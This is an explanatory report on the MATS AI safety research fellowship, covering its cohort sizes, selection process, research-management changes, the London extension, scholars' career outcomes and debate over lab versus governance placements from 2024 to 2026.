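# Growth of the MATS AI Alignment Research Program, 2024–2026

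## What MATS is and how large it was before 2024

MATS is a nonprofit research fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It pairs people fairly new to the field with established researchers for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work, mostly in Berkeley, California, with a smaller group in London. It then funds many of the participants for another 6 to 12 months. The initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. MATS counts 631 participants since late 2021 on its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. It called participants scholars for most of its history and now calls them fellows, but the role is the same.

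*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, by Rocket (a username), Gil and other MATS staff, explains why such a program might be needed. Senior safety researchers have little time, and taking on a junior colleague means arranging funding, a desk and housing. MATS handles all three, and the researchers get help with their projects and some practice at supervising. The staff regard mentors' time as the main limit on the program, and they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. In summer 2023 MATS also could not afford every scholar its mentors wanted, so its executives rationed places among the mentors.

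### From application to extension

MATS considers applicants of any background who will be 18 by the start date, including people who have never worked on AI safety. Applicants for the summer 2026 cohort fill in a general application between mid-December 2025 and January 18, 2026, which MATS expects to take an hour or two. They choose one or more tracks, which are broad research areas such as experiments on machine-learning models, or policy and governance. Applicants may not use language models to write their answers unless a particular test allows it.

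By the end of January she hears whether she has got through. If so, she applies to streams within her tracks. A stream is a research agenda led by one or more mentors, who are established researchers that supervise scholars. She can apply to as many streams as she likes, and MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Over the next two months she may have to take a coding test, a work test or an interview, depending on the stream, and MATS may send her references a questionnaire. MATS makes offers between mid-March and early April, and tells successful applicants who their mentor is likely to be.

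Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), runs a stream with its own schedule. He closed applications to it on December 23. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 candidates would then spend five weeks in an online trial, and only some would continue to the full program.

In June the physicist moves to Berkeley for the main phase, which lasts twelve weeks at 40 hours a week. MATS provides housing, lunch and dinner, office space, a stipend of $1,250 a week, and $2,000 a week of computing power for her experiments. If she is not American, MATS can arrange a J-1 exchange visa. Roughly half of all scholars come from abroad.

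Each scholar is due at least an hour a week with their mentor, with messages in between. The mentoring varies a lot by stream. Several mentors share one application and work as a "megastream", and their scholars start with a session in which dozens of researchers pitch projects. These researchers come from the leading AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and elsewhere. Scholars get about a week to try projects out before they state their preferences, and whoever pitched the project they end up with becomes their main mentor. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, scholars work in its offices and often see a mentor for two or three hours a week. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and let the scholars decide how to pursue it.

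She also has a research manager, a MATS employee who meets most scholars and mentors every week to keep projects moving. The job is closer to coaching and project management than to scientific supervision. For this role, MATS has hired a former US diplomat and a man who spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team.

This job grew out of coaching on Scholar Support, a team MATS set up in the winter of 2022–23. The coaches didn't share what scholars told them with mentors, because mentors help decide who gets further funding and a scholar in difficulty might prefer to hide it from them. After summer 2023, Rocket and colleagues came to think that strict confidentiality was wasting useful information, and they planned to have the team also help mentors manage research.

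Around the middle of the main phase, the physicist hands in a research plan with a threat model (how AI might cause the harm she is worried about), a theory of change (how her project would make that harm less likely) and a list of what she intends to produce. At the end, she presents a poster to other safety researchers at a symposium. The format has varied, and in summer 2023 scholars gave ten-minute talks.

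She can then apply for the extension, a further period of funded research. MATS decides based on her mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of her work on the two milestones. In recent cohorts, it has accepted roughly 80% of applicants, and about 75% of all scholars have continued into the extension. Hers would begin in September 2026, about two weeks after the main phase, and she could work in Berkeley, in London or remotely. Her mentor would still advise her, but MATS would expect her to run the project largely on her own. She would finish around March 2027 with six months of funding, or around September 2027 with twelve, which would be about twenty months after she first applied to MATS.

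For scholars who stay on, the extension is the longer part of the program. MATS estimates that it makes up about 60% of the total time scholars spend there. A cohort's size includes only the people who enter the main phase, but MATS is usually supporting a good part of an earlier cohort at the same time.

### Origin, names and numbering

The program began at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In the autumn of 2021, SERI ran a six-week trial of "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". ML stands for machine learning, and alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor. According to SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, each participant finished the trial by writing a clearer and fuller version of an existing piece of alignment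 research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum website. Hubinger used the results to decide who would move on to new research with a mentor. SERI expected 10 to 15 of these rewritten pieces, which suggests that about a dozen people took part.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, helped pay for this first round and described it as a two-month program for students. Two of the co-founders still lead MATS. Ryan Kidd, a physicist by training, is chief executive, and Christian Smith is chief operating officer.

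The program used the Stanford name for about two years. It was still advertising as SERI MATS in April 2023, but by the autumn its call for applicants used the name "MATS (previously SERI MATS)". The full name had also gained an ampersand by then, becoming "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars".

The next change is harder to date, because MATS does not appear to have announced it. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) still used the old expansion in September 2025, as did the notice for Nanda's stream on November 24. Kidd now describes himself as head of "Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security (MATS) Research", but he uses the new name for his whole career there since 2022, so his profile doesn't help with the date. By May 2026 the new wording was on the Alignment Forum's *SERI MATS* page, whose title still has the Stanford initials, but MATS's own newsletter page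 kept the old wording that month. Most likely the switch came between late November 2025 and May 2026, and MATS made it piecemeal.

MATS counts the round that began with Hubinger's trial, in winter 2021–22, as its first cohort. SERI called summer 2022 the second iteration, and summer 2023 was the fourth. The main phase of each cohort has a number ending in .0, and its extension has the same number ending in .1. Winter 2023–24 is therefore 5.0, and its extension is 5.1. Summer 2025 was 8.0.

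MATS calls summer 2022 its "first full-scale program", although it was the second cohort. Its *Winter 2023* label refers to the winter that began in 2022.

### Cohort sizes before winter 2023–24

| Cohort | Season | Scholars | Mentors | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Winter 2021–22 | About a dozen in the trial | 1 in the trial | Six-week trial, then research for those selected |
| 2.0 | Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 5 weeks online, 8 weeks in Berkeley |
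| 3.0 | Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 6 weeks online, 2 months in Berkeley |
| 4.0 | Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4 weeks online, 8 weeks mostly in Berkeley |

Nearly all of the early growth came between summer 2022 and the following winter, when the number of scholars almost doubled and the number of mentors more than doubled. The program then stayed about the same size, with two more scholars and two fewer mentors in summer 2023. A shortage of money that summer probably explains part of the pause in growth, since MATS had mentors who would have taken more scholars.

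The summer 2023 cohort is the first with a detailed public account. Rocket and colleagues report 461 applicants, of whom 69 were accepted into a month of remote training. Some mentors then made a second cut, and 60 scholars went on to the main research phase, 50 in person and 10 remotely. The retrospective's acceptance rate of about 15% is based on the 69 who entered training; the rate for the 60 who reached the main phase was 13%. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 31% to zero, because one mentor found nobody who met the standard.

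The training month had mixed results. The scholars shared one course, Alignment 201, which had four discussion sessions. About a quarter of the scholars attended none and only about 15% attended all four, probably because many mentors had set their own reading lists and some told their scholars to give the course lower priority.

Comparisons between this cohort and later ones need some care because the program has changed. The main phase in 2023 lasted eight weeks, so 60 scholars did 480 scholar-weeks of research. In a twelve-week program, they would have done 720.

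The extension was also smaller. Thirty-three scholars applied and 25 were accepted, 16 of whom went to an office in London. The 25 accepted were 42% of the cohort, whereas three-quarters continue now. The acceptance rate among applicants was 76%, close to today's 80%, but a larger share of scholars now apply. One likely reason is that MATS now arranges funding for those it accepts, whereas in 2023 it considered whether applicants had already won a grant elsewhere.

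### Where the figures come from

Most of the numbers about MATS come from MATS itself, through retrospectives its staff write after a cohort ends, its website and application notices, and posts by its leaders. Grantmakers publish how much they have given, but the counts of scholars and mentors come from MATS.

Counts of past participants are fairly reliable, since MATS had to house and feed most of them. Figures in application notices are less reliable because they describe plans, which can change. For example, the notice for summer 2023 and the retrospective each list 15 mentors, but Daniel Kokotajlo appears only in the notice and Claudia Shi only in the retrospective.

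Survey results are weaker evidence. After summer 2023, MATS asked scholars how large a grant they would have accepted in place of their coaching sessions. The average answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. One scholar answered $40,000 and confirmed when asked that this wasn't a typo. Surveys of former scholars are also limited by low response rates. In 2024, 46% of alumni from the first four cohorts responded to MATS's survey.

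Kidd himself has written that independent analysis is "obviously to be preferred" to internal analysis. He thinks it would be hard to do well, because the most important outcome, a lower risk of catastrophe, can't be observed directly, and nearer-term proxies may be misleading. He would like to see an outside evaluator for AI safety projects, like the charity evaluator GiveWell, and said he would fund one if not for the obvious conflict of interest.

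## The winter 2023–24 cohort: 63 scholars and 20 mentors

The winter 2023–24 cohort (MATS 5.0) had 63 scholars in its main phase, three more than in summer 2023. The main phase also grew from eight weeks to ten, so the cohort did about 630 scholar-weeks of research, compared with 480 in the summer.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes the cohort in detail. It appeared in May 2024, about two months after the main phase ended, which was too early to know much about where the scholars would end up working.

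Their introduction gives the number of mentors as 20, but they later name 23, of whom seven had mentored for MATS before and 16 were new. They don't explain the difference. On either count, the number of mentors had grown much faster than the number of scholars since the summer, when there were 15 mentors. The scholars were spread unevenly among the mentors, ten of them with Neel Nanda.

Money was still tight, and MATS again had to ration places among its mentors.

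### Who took part

MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, compared with 13% of a slightly larger pool in the summer. Individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants, and many set demanding tasks. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours trying to make progress on a small open problem in interpretability. David Dalrymple, who works on AI systems with provable safety properties, asked applicants for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system and why they liked it.

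MATS also paid a testing company, CodeSignal, to check the programming skills of applicants to the more experimental streams. It could only afford tests for 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application first to decide who should take one. Of the scholars MATS accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. One mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score and later wished that applicants had more programming experience.

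Almost half of the scholars were students, up from about a third in the summer. About 28% had a PhD or were working toward one, and 3% had no college education. MATS asked scholars what they would most likely have done that winter without the program. About a quarter said they would have done alignment research on their own, 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor.

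### Four changes since the summer

MATS cut the scholars' stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which by its own estimate made room for about 18 more scholars. Without the cut, the cohort would probably have been smaller than the previous one.

MATS also moved the whole program to Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley, where many scholars both lived and worked. MATS worried that this would blur the line between work and home, but 44 of the 56 scholars who answered a question about it said the balance felt right. Eight said they had worked too much. Some mentors were less happy with Lighthaven as an office, and one complained of having to meet scholars on a couch in a public area.

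The third change was to replace Alignment 201, the course that many scholars had skipped in the summer, with seven weekly discussions on strategy. Topics included how hard alignment is and which government measures would reduce the risk. Scholars were enrolled in a group by default but could opt out. The median scholar went to four of the seven discussions, and more than half would have preferred fewer. One scholar said that giving up half a day for reading and discussion became much harder as deadlines approached. MATS decided to make the groups opt-in.

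### From Scholar Support to research management

The fourth change affected the staff as much as the scholars. In summer 2023, scholars who wanted coaching from Scholar Support had to book it. Rocket and colleagues found that 49 of the 60 did so at least once, but ten scholars used half of the hours. Scholars with the same mentor might see different coaches, which made it hard for the staff to notice problems that affected a whole stream. The coaches usually didn't meet the mentors.

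In autumn 2023, a MATS coordinator in London and the mentor Ethan Perez tried a new arrangement in which the coordinator met each of Perez's scholars every week, whether or not they had asked for help. Each time, the coordinator asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power the scholar needed, and whether they had any feedback for Perez. The coordinator put the answers into a weekly report. Perez said the reports added "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins, and wished they had started sooner.

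MATS adopted this model for the winter and called it research management. Of the 56 scholars who completed the final survey, 92% met a research manager at least once. Scholars could still take personal conflicts or emotional difficulties to a separate community manager, and MATS tried to keep those conversations apart from decisions about scholars' progress.

MATS asked scholars in both cohorts to value the help they had received, including as an equivalent grant.

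| Scholars' answers | Scholar Support, summer 2023 | Research management, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9/10 | 7.9/10 |
| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 |
| Equivalent grant, average | $3,705 | $1,711 |
| Extra productive hours, median | 8 over 8 weeks | 10 over 10 weeks |
| Extra productive hours, average | 22 | 21 |

By these measures, scholars found the new service about as useful as the old one. The median gain was an hour a week in both cohorts. The average grant value fell by more than half, but the summer average included the scholar who answered $40,000.

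The benefit was clearer for mentors. Rocket and colleagues report that the median mentor valued research management at $3,000 and the average was $5,900, though they note that mentors may simply have higher-paying jobs and put a higher price on their time. One mentor said the manager's weekly meetings revealed small problems and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have caught late or missed. But an experienced researcher working alone didn't think the meetings were a great use of time, and 40% of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience.

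Research management could also help the program grow, because a mentor who has help with supervision might take more scholars. Nearly all mentors (95%) said that another scholar would take time away from their own projects, and 20% said it would take time away from their existing scholars. But it is unclear how much mentor time the managers saved. The median mentor gained four productive hours over the ten weeks, and 57% said they would probably not have given scholars this extra help themselves, so for them a research manager meant more support for their scholars but not necessarily less work. Most mentors already had fewer scholars than they wanted because of the budget. MATS planned to hire three or four more research managers for summer 2024.

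One reader of the retrospective suggested that scholars gradually take over writing the weekly reports, since keeping a supervisor informed is a skill researchers need. A staff member agreed that researchers need this skill but thought the main phase was too short to spend much time on it, and suggested a workshop near the end or practice during the extension.

### How MATS measured results

Scholars rated their own skills at the start and end of the program, and mentors rated them halfway through. Every scholar also had to write a research plan and give a talk. Ten former scholars graded the plans out of 100, with 40 points for the theory of change, 40 for the planned activities and 20 for the threat model. The audience at the closing symposium, which included other scholars, graded the talks.

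The median research plan scored 76 and the average talk scored 86, compared with summer averages of 74 and 86. The grades gave scholars feedback, and the plans also counted toward extension decisions. Because different people graded each cohort, the scores are weak evidence of whether the program had improved.

Scholars' average likelihood of recommending MATS was 9.2 out of 10, up from 8.9. They rated their mentors 8.1, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the program. Half of the rest chose the other scholars in the cohort. Mentors' average likelihood of recommending the program was 8.2, including one mentor who answered 2. MATS attributed that answer to circumstances unrelated to the quality of the program.

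Far fewer mentors than expected said that taking part had advanced their own research agenda. Rocket and colleagues think first-time mentors had hoped to achieve more than was possible in ten weeks.

On average, scholars rated themselves higher at the end of the program than at the start, by 1.5 points out of 10 for technical skills, 1.9 for knowledge of other organizations' research, and 1.4 for research judgment. There was no comparison group, so some of this improvement might have happened in any ten weeks of full-time research. A few scholars rated themselves lower at the end, perhaps because they had learned how much they didn't know. Mentors tended to rate scholars more highly than scholars rated themselves.

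The most striking results are the mentors' predictions. MATS asked which career outcomes they thought it likely that each scholar "could achieve in the next year if they wanted to". Mentors assessed 56 scholars:

- 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper at a top conference.
- 23 (41%) could get a job offer from a lab's safety team.
- 9 (16%) could found a new AI safety research organization.

These are forecasts, and fairly generous ones, since a scholar could count as able to get an offer without ever applying to a lab. The mentors also weren't neutral judges, because they had chosen these scholars and were supervising them at the time. The question didn't account for the number of jobs either, so 23 scholars might each be good enough for a safety team that has room for only a few of them.

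Later evidence gives some reason for caution about the lab forecast. About five months after the extension, MATS followed up with 18 of the scholars who had stayed on for it and found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and had done so. The group is small and probably leaves out anyone a lab hired straight after the main phase.

### The research mix

About 44% of the scholars' research was on interpretability. Another 18% was on evaluations and demonstrations of what AI models can do, and 17% was on oversight and control, ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm from any that prove untrustworthy. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, made up 8%, and formal verification 3%.

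Figures for interpretability vary with the counting method. It featured in 52% of the symposium talks. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out the algorithms a model has learned, featured in 37%, up from about a fifth of projects in the summer. Nanda's stream, which made up almost a sixth of the cohort, partly explains the increase.

MATS thought this was too much interpretability. It describes its choice of mentors as a portfolio of bets, so that some research agendas may succeed if others fail. Rocket and colleagues also estimate that the whole field has around 500 technical researchers, so a program with 60 scholars could unintentionally shift the field's priorities. For summer 2024, MATS planned to reduce interpretability to 35%, raise oversight and control to 27%, and keep evaluations about the same. Interpretability would still be the largest area, and it remained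 the most popular among applicants and potential mentors.

The planned mix included little governance, the study of the laws and institutions that might make AI safer. MATS had historically focused on technical work. In its retrospective, MATS promised a trial with at least two technical governance mentors for the summer.

### The dispute over labs and governance

Commenters on the post by Rocket and colleagues argued at length about whether MATS was training people for the right jobs. The argument started with a survey of 23 scholars about which organizations they wanted to see at a career fair. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the most popular. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, suspected that most scholars would do more good at the British or American government's AI safety institute, at the independent evaluator METR, or in new organizations.

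Kidd replied that many scholars were working on interpretability or oversight, and that some of the world's leading teams in those areas were at the labs. He wrote that scholars seemed to like the idea of working at a safety institute but wanted to continue the research they had already started. He also thought it was hard for new organizations to raise money. And the survey had asked only which employers should come to the fair.

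Nanda defended the labs' safety teams more directly, while admitting that as a Google DeepMind employee he was "obviously pretty biased". He argued that whoever builds artificial general intelligence should have an excellent alignment team, and that some alignment research requires direct access to the most advanced models. He also thought labs were better places for early-career researchers to learn engineering. He was skeptical of inexperienced people founding organizations, because it is so hard to do well.

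Akash didn't deny that lab safety teams do useful work, but objected that MATS chooses both the mentors and the scholars, so it can't treat the scholars' interests as outside its control. Labs are popular employers that pay well, and Akash thought they needed less help with recruitment than governments did. ERA, another research fellowship, was giving two-thirds of its places to governance and technical governance, and Akash wanted MATS to move much closer to that. Nanda's argument doesn't really answer this objection. It makes sense for many scholars to apply to labs if 44% of them do interpretability, but Akash was questioning whether that share should be so high.

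Kidd accepted that money and status might attract some scholars to labs, but he thought most were strongly motivated to reduce the risks from AI. Mentors had rated scholars on this motivation, giving a median score of 8 out of 10, and 85% of scholars scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated by the risks but might switch to something else if the work became too personally inconvenient.

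Another commenter objected that many of these mentors worked at labs or closely with them. The mentors had made the same career choice that worried the critics, so their opinion of the scholars' motives wasn't very reassuring.

Kidd then reported that lab mentors gave their scholars an average of 7.3, while other mentors gave 8.0. Of the scholars who scored 5 or below, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of those who scored 6 or more. Kidd suggested that lab mentors were stricter judges or that their scholars were less motivated, and thought it was probably a bit of both. The commenter thought lower motivation was much more likely. It isn't possible to tell from the ratings, because each mentor rated only their own scholars. The ratings suggest that lab mentors weren't covering up weak motivation by giving everyone high marks, but the worry about who was joining those streams remains.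 Both averages were lower than the 8.9 that mentors had given the summer 2023 cohort.

Kidd said the problem in governance was finding mentors. MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It tried again for the winter with little success. For the next two cohorts, it approached 25 people, asked them to spread the word, and heard from seven who were interested. By the time of the discussion, it had four governance mentors for summer 2024. Kidd thought that other fellowships were already using most of the available people, and that some governance researchers might not want to be associated with alignment or the Berkeley community around it.

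These numbers support Kidd's claim that governance mentors were hard to find, but also suggest that looking harder helped. Akash was pleased by the outreach and agreed that such mentors might be scarcer.

Kidd added that MATS was "not currently bottlenecked on funding for our current Summer plans" and hoped the same would be true of the following winter. This was a change from the cohort that had just finished. He was referring only to existing plans, and a larger program would still need more money.

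## The extension phase in London, from spring 2024

Fifty of the 63 scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort applied to continue their research after the main phase. Those who stayed generally felt they had only just built momentum. In ten weeks they had chosen a project, got to know the field and started experiments, but were still far from publishable results.

Scholars described the main phase as a period of exploration, full of talks and events, and the extension as the time when they completed their experiments and wrote papers. Many said the extension was the only part of the program in which they produced work that others could judge. Sara Price, a scholar, called it the most valuable part of MATS because the looser structure left more time to explore and to work with people from other streams.

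### Why London

MATS was already running extensions in London before 2024. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $245,000 for a London extension of the third cohort (*Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*, 2023). The grant went to Conjecture, an AI company that was working with MATS.

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023 and became the extension's main base. It is a shared office for small research organizations, training programs and individual researchers. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues name Apollo Research and the course provider BlueDot Impact among the organizations there. Residents get a desk they can use at any hour, meals, talks by visiting researchers, and help with immigration and housing. Kidd and Smith were on LISA's six-person team.

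MATS had only one staff member in London during extension 4.1, which followed the summer 2023 cohort. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight of MATS wrote that this extension "would not have been possible without LISA". Sleight also sat on LISA's advisory board, so his view isn't neutral, but it is hard to see how one person could have set up an office while supporting 16 scholars.

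London had other attractions. Fox and colleagues called it the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI labs had offices, and the British government had recently set up its AI safety institute there. They thought many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't or wouldn't move to California because of visas, partners or family. London also made meetings easier for scholars whose mentors were in or near Britain's time zone.

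Immigration rules also mattered, because MATS found that scholars could get a visa for up to six months of independent research in Britain, whereas the US typically limited visitors to three months. The US limit depends on how the scholar enters. In its notice for winter 2024–25, MATS told applicants that they could stay for up to 90 days under the visa waiver program, which covers citizens of certain countries, or up to 180 days on a B-1 business visa. Ten weeks in Berkeley would use 70 of the 90 days. Even a B-1 would have been too short for a scholar to do both phases in Berkeley without leaving the country, since the main phase, a two-week break and the spring 2024 extension add up to about 200 days.

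### Extension 5.1: who got in and where they worked

Extension 5.1 ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024, although scholars could start later. MATS based its admission decisions on three things:

- an endorsement from the scholar's mentor;
- independent funding, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individual researchers;
- a strong research plan, which former scholars and outside contractors graded.

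MATS accepted 36 of the 50 applicants, or 72%. The mentors' endorsements probably didn't rule out many people. Rocket and colleagues report that mentors gave scholars an average rating of 8.1 out of 10 for how strongly they believed the scholar should receive support to continue.

MATS says the previous extension had 26 scholars, while Rocket and colleagues say it accepted 25. By either count, the extension had grown much faster than the main phase. About 57% of the winter cohort stayed on, compared with 42% of the summer cohort.

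The additional places, however, went to scholars who worked outside London. Of the 36 scholars, about 45% (roughly 16) worked at LISA, 11% (roughly four) at FAR Labs, a shared AI safety office in Berkeley, and 45% (roughly 16) remotely. Sixteen scholars had also gone to London in the previous extension.

Most remote scholars gave visas or personal circumstances as their reason. Some lived in the US and preferred not to work in Berkeley. MATS didn't usually pay for other offices, though a few remote scholars got access to one. Even in London, only 58% of those who had signed up for LISA used it regularly, and 17% spent little or no time there. LISA billed each scholar separately, which made extra work for everyone involved.

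### Research without a timetable

MATS deliberately gave the extension little structure, and many scholars planned their work around two submission deadlines. The deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, was May 22, about seven weeks after the extension officially began. The deadline for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability was a week later.

At LISA, MATS staff started lightning talks on Tuesdays, and outside speakers came on Thursdays. MATS also took scholars to Google DeepMind's London office, where they could pitch their projects to its safety researchers.

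Mentors were usually less involved than they had been in Berkeley, so research managers became more important. MATS increased the London research management team to two full-time staff and offered research management to every scholar by default, including weekly meetings and help with conference papers. Scholars largely found this very helpful, more so than in the main phase. They valued help with setting priorities and dealing with their mentors, and having someone to listen when the work was going badly.

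The service worked less well for people who had never had a manager. Some junior scholars didn't know what to ask for, and others wanted the managers to contact them more often so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". In one case, nobody had introduced new scholars to the earlier scholar whose research they were extending. MATS thinks an early conversation could have saved several weeks.

Nobody dropped out, but some scholars struggled with motivation or felt isolated. They were evenly divided among those who had achieved less than they set out to, about as much, and more. They advised later scholars to find collaborators early, make a plan before starting, and prepare for a mentor who might be much harder to reach.

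### What the scholars published

About 75% of the scholars published their work as a conference paper, a blog post or a collection of code. This is the main evidence that the extension does what MATS intends, although a blog post is much easier to publish than a conference paper.

The number of scholars who produced peer-reviewed papers is less clear, because MATS uses the figure of 57% in two ways. In one place, it is the share of scholars with published work who had work accepted by a conference. In another, it is the share of the whole cohort who had published a peer-reviewed paper. Since 75% of scholars published something, the first reading gives 43% of the cohort, or about 15 of 36 people, while the second gives about 21.

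Neither reading gives a whole number of people in a group of 36, so the arithmetic doesn't show which is right. The lower figure is safer to use. Under either reading, a large share of the scholars still had no peer-reviewed paper after about six months across both phases of the program.

### Where they went next

MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 scholars in late 2024, about five months after the extension. Of these, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety and four (22%) were doing some work related to it. The other three (17%) had no paid work.

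A second breakdown, by type of job, is also inconsistent. MATS says 6% joined technical safety organizations, but elsewhere it says about 17% found work at established organizations. The table converts the breakdown's percentages into numbers of people.

| Situation about five months later | Share of respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
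| No paid work | 17% | 3 |
| Gaining skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Co-founded a safety organization | One person | 1 |
| Joined an existing organization | 6% or about 17% | 1 or 3 |

The total is 18, the number who responded, if the last row has three people, but only 16 if it has one. This suggests that the larger figure gives the fuller count. But "established organizations" may include employers that don't work on safety, in which case both figures could be correct and two people are missing from the narrower breakdown. A smaller problem is that if 15 people were doing at least some safety work and three were unemployed, nobody is left to be the person in industry outside AI safety.

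The most common outcome was therefore independent research, which is less secure than a job and usually depends on short grants. Most of the scholars considering it had worried about its stability.

Few of the scholars got the job they had hoped for. Near the end of the extension, 16 of them, mostly from LISA, answered a survey about their plans. Almost all wanted to join an existing safety organization, and many hoped to join a frontier lab. Several tried to join one, but five months later MATS had no clear case of anyone succeeding. One person was working at a lab in a technical role unrelated to safety, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed.

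Other plans worked out better. Two scholars entered or continued a PhD as intended, and one co-founded Decode Research, a new safety organization. Another got a job at a safety organization and thought they probably wouldn't have got it without MATS.

The scholars had expected some of the difficulties. At least 60% of respondents to the first survey worried about their technical readiness, mentioning that leading labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience. Between 30% and 50% raised visas or location as a problem. Fox and colleagues had already argued that many strong scholars struggle to find a position after MATS because existing organizations have so few openings, which was one of their reasons for creating LISA.

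These results are too limited to show much about the extension's effect on careers. Half of the scholars didn't take part in the follow-up, and there was no comparison with similar people who hadn't stayed on. Five months is also a short time to find a research job. But the three unemployed scholars can't all have been briefly between jobs, and MATS saw their situation as partly its own failure. Some had lacked a backup plan, and others had too little research or engineering experience for the jobs they wanted. Research managers had sometimes encouraged scholars to think about their careers, but MATS had no set process for this. It planned to offer regular career coaching and to identify scholars at risk much earlier.

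### From four months to a year

The next two extensions kept roughly the same length. MATS's *Program Overview* lists September 9 to December 20, 2024 for extension 6.1, which took place at LISA and in Berkeley. Extension 7.1 followed the winter 2024–25 cohort, and MATS again advertised four months, with London as the default location.

In its March 2025 notice for the summer 2025 cohort, MATS offered an extension of 6 to 12 months, up from the previous standard of 4 months. The extension was still in London by default. The new length would have begun with extension 8.1 in autumn 2025.

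MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for winter 2026 offers extensions of four to six months, in London, Berkeley, Boston or Washington, but MATS's 2026 notices all describe a longer extension. The page was probably a mixture of old and new text, because it lists dates for both the winter 2026 and summer 2025 main phases.

Figures for the size of each extension are patchier.

| Extension | Follows the cohort of | Length | Scholars |
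|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Winter 2023–24 | About 4 months | 36 |
| 6.1 | Summer 2024 | About 3½ months, as scheduled | No separate figure |
| 7.1 | Winter 2024–25 | 4 months, as advertised | No separate figure |
| 8.1 | Summer 2025 | 6–12 months, as advertised | Probably 70–80 |
| 9.1 | Winter 2026 | 6–12 months | Probably 70–80 |
| 10.1 | Summer 2026 | 6–12 months | About 80 expected |

The last three sizes come from MATS's *Program Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from July 2026. It refers only to "recent" extensions of 70 to 80 people, which most likely means 8.1 and 9.1. That size is plausible for 8.1, at least, because the main phase before it had 98 scholars, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and MATS says three-quarters usually stay on, which would be about 74.

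The extension had therefore roughly doubled in size since spring 2024. The research time MATS had to support had more than tripled, from 144 person-months (36 people for four months) to 450 (75 people for six months), or more if some stay for a full year.

Extensions have also begun to overlap. Scholars who started extension 10.1 in September 2026 will continue until at least March 2027. A smaller autumn cohort finished its main phase on December 4, and MATS planned to start its extension that month. MATS could therefore have to support well over 80 extension scholars at once.

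### Who gets an extension now

The admission method has changed more than the outcome. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS said its decisions depended largely on mentors' endorsements and outside funding. For summer 2025, it replaced the funding requirement with a double-blind review of the research plan, in which scholars and reviewers don't know each other's identities.

The acceptance rate has risen slightly, from 72% in spring 2024 to the roughly 80% MATS reports for recent cohorts. In its notice for winter 2027, MATS gives a rate of more than 80%.

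About three-quarters of each cohort continues into the extension, which makes it closer to a normal second stage of the program than a selection of the strongest scholars from the main phase, which is how MATS describes it. The remaining scholars either don't want to continue or aren't accepted. Selection is stricter before the main phase.

MATS also says in a job advertisement that by the end of the extension, scholars typically have at least one publication at a major machine-learning conference and have secured their next position. It gives no figures. Such results would be a clear improvement on spring 2024, when at most about half of the scholars had a peer-reviewed paper and three of the 18 respondents were out of work. A longer extension could well explain such an improvement, since scholars with six months or more can revise and resubmit a rejected paper.

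### London as a site for the main phase

Scholars used to go to London after Berkeley, but some now start there. In its guidance for winter 2026, MATS said that a few mentors worked in the UK and might want their scholars at the London office. MATS also said it would try to find room there for anyone who couldn't get a US visa in time.

Scholars in the summer 2026 program could work in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on their mentor's preference, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. The Alignment Research Center said it might also take someone in London. MATS held its first London symposium that summer as a closing event for scholars there.

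MATS lists Berkeley and London as the two sites of the main phase in its notices for autumn 2026 and winter 2027. Most scholars still go to Berkeley, and MATS doesn't publish a count for London.

Visas are a weaker argument for London than they were in 2024. MATS can now help with visas for Berkeley but not for London, so the London office is a useful fallback only for people who can already enter Britain or can arrange a visa themselves. The longer extension makes this harder, because a six-month stay barely covers the shortest extension and is too short for a twelve-month one.

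### The present office and LISA

By April 2026, when MATS advertised for its first community manager in London, it had a director there and its own office on Central Street, according to MATS's *Community Manager (London)* (2026). MATS uses space run by the co-working company Fora, according to *Office Manager (London)* (2026). An October advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), gives the location as Old Street, which is probably the same office, since Central Street runs into Old Street.

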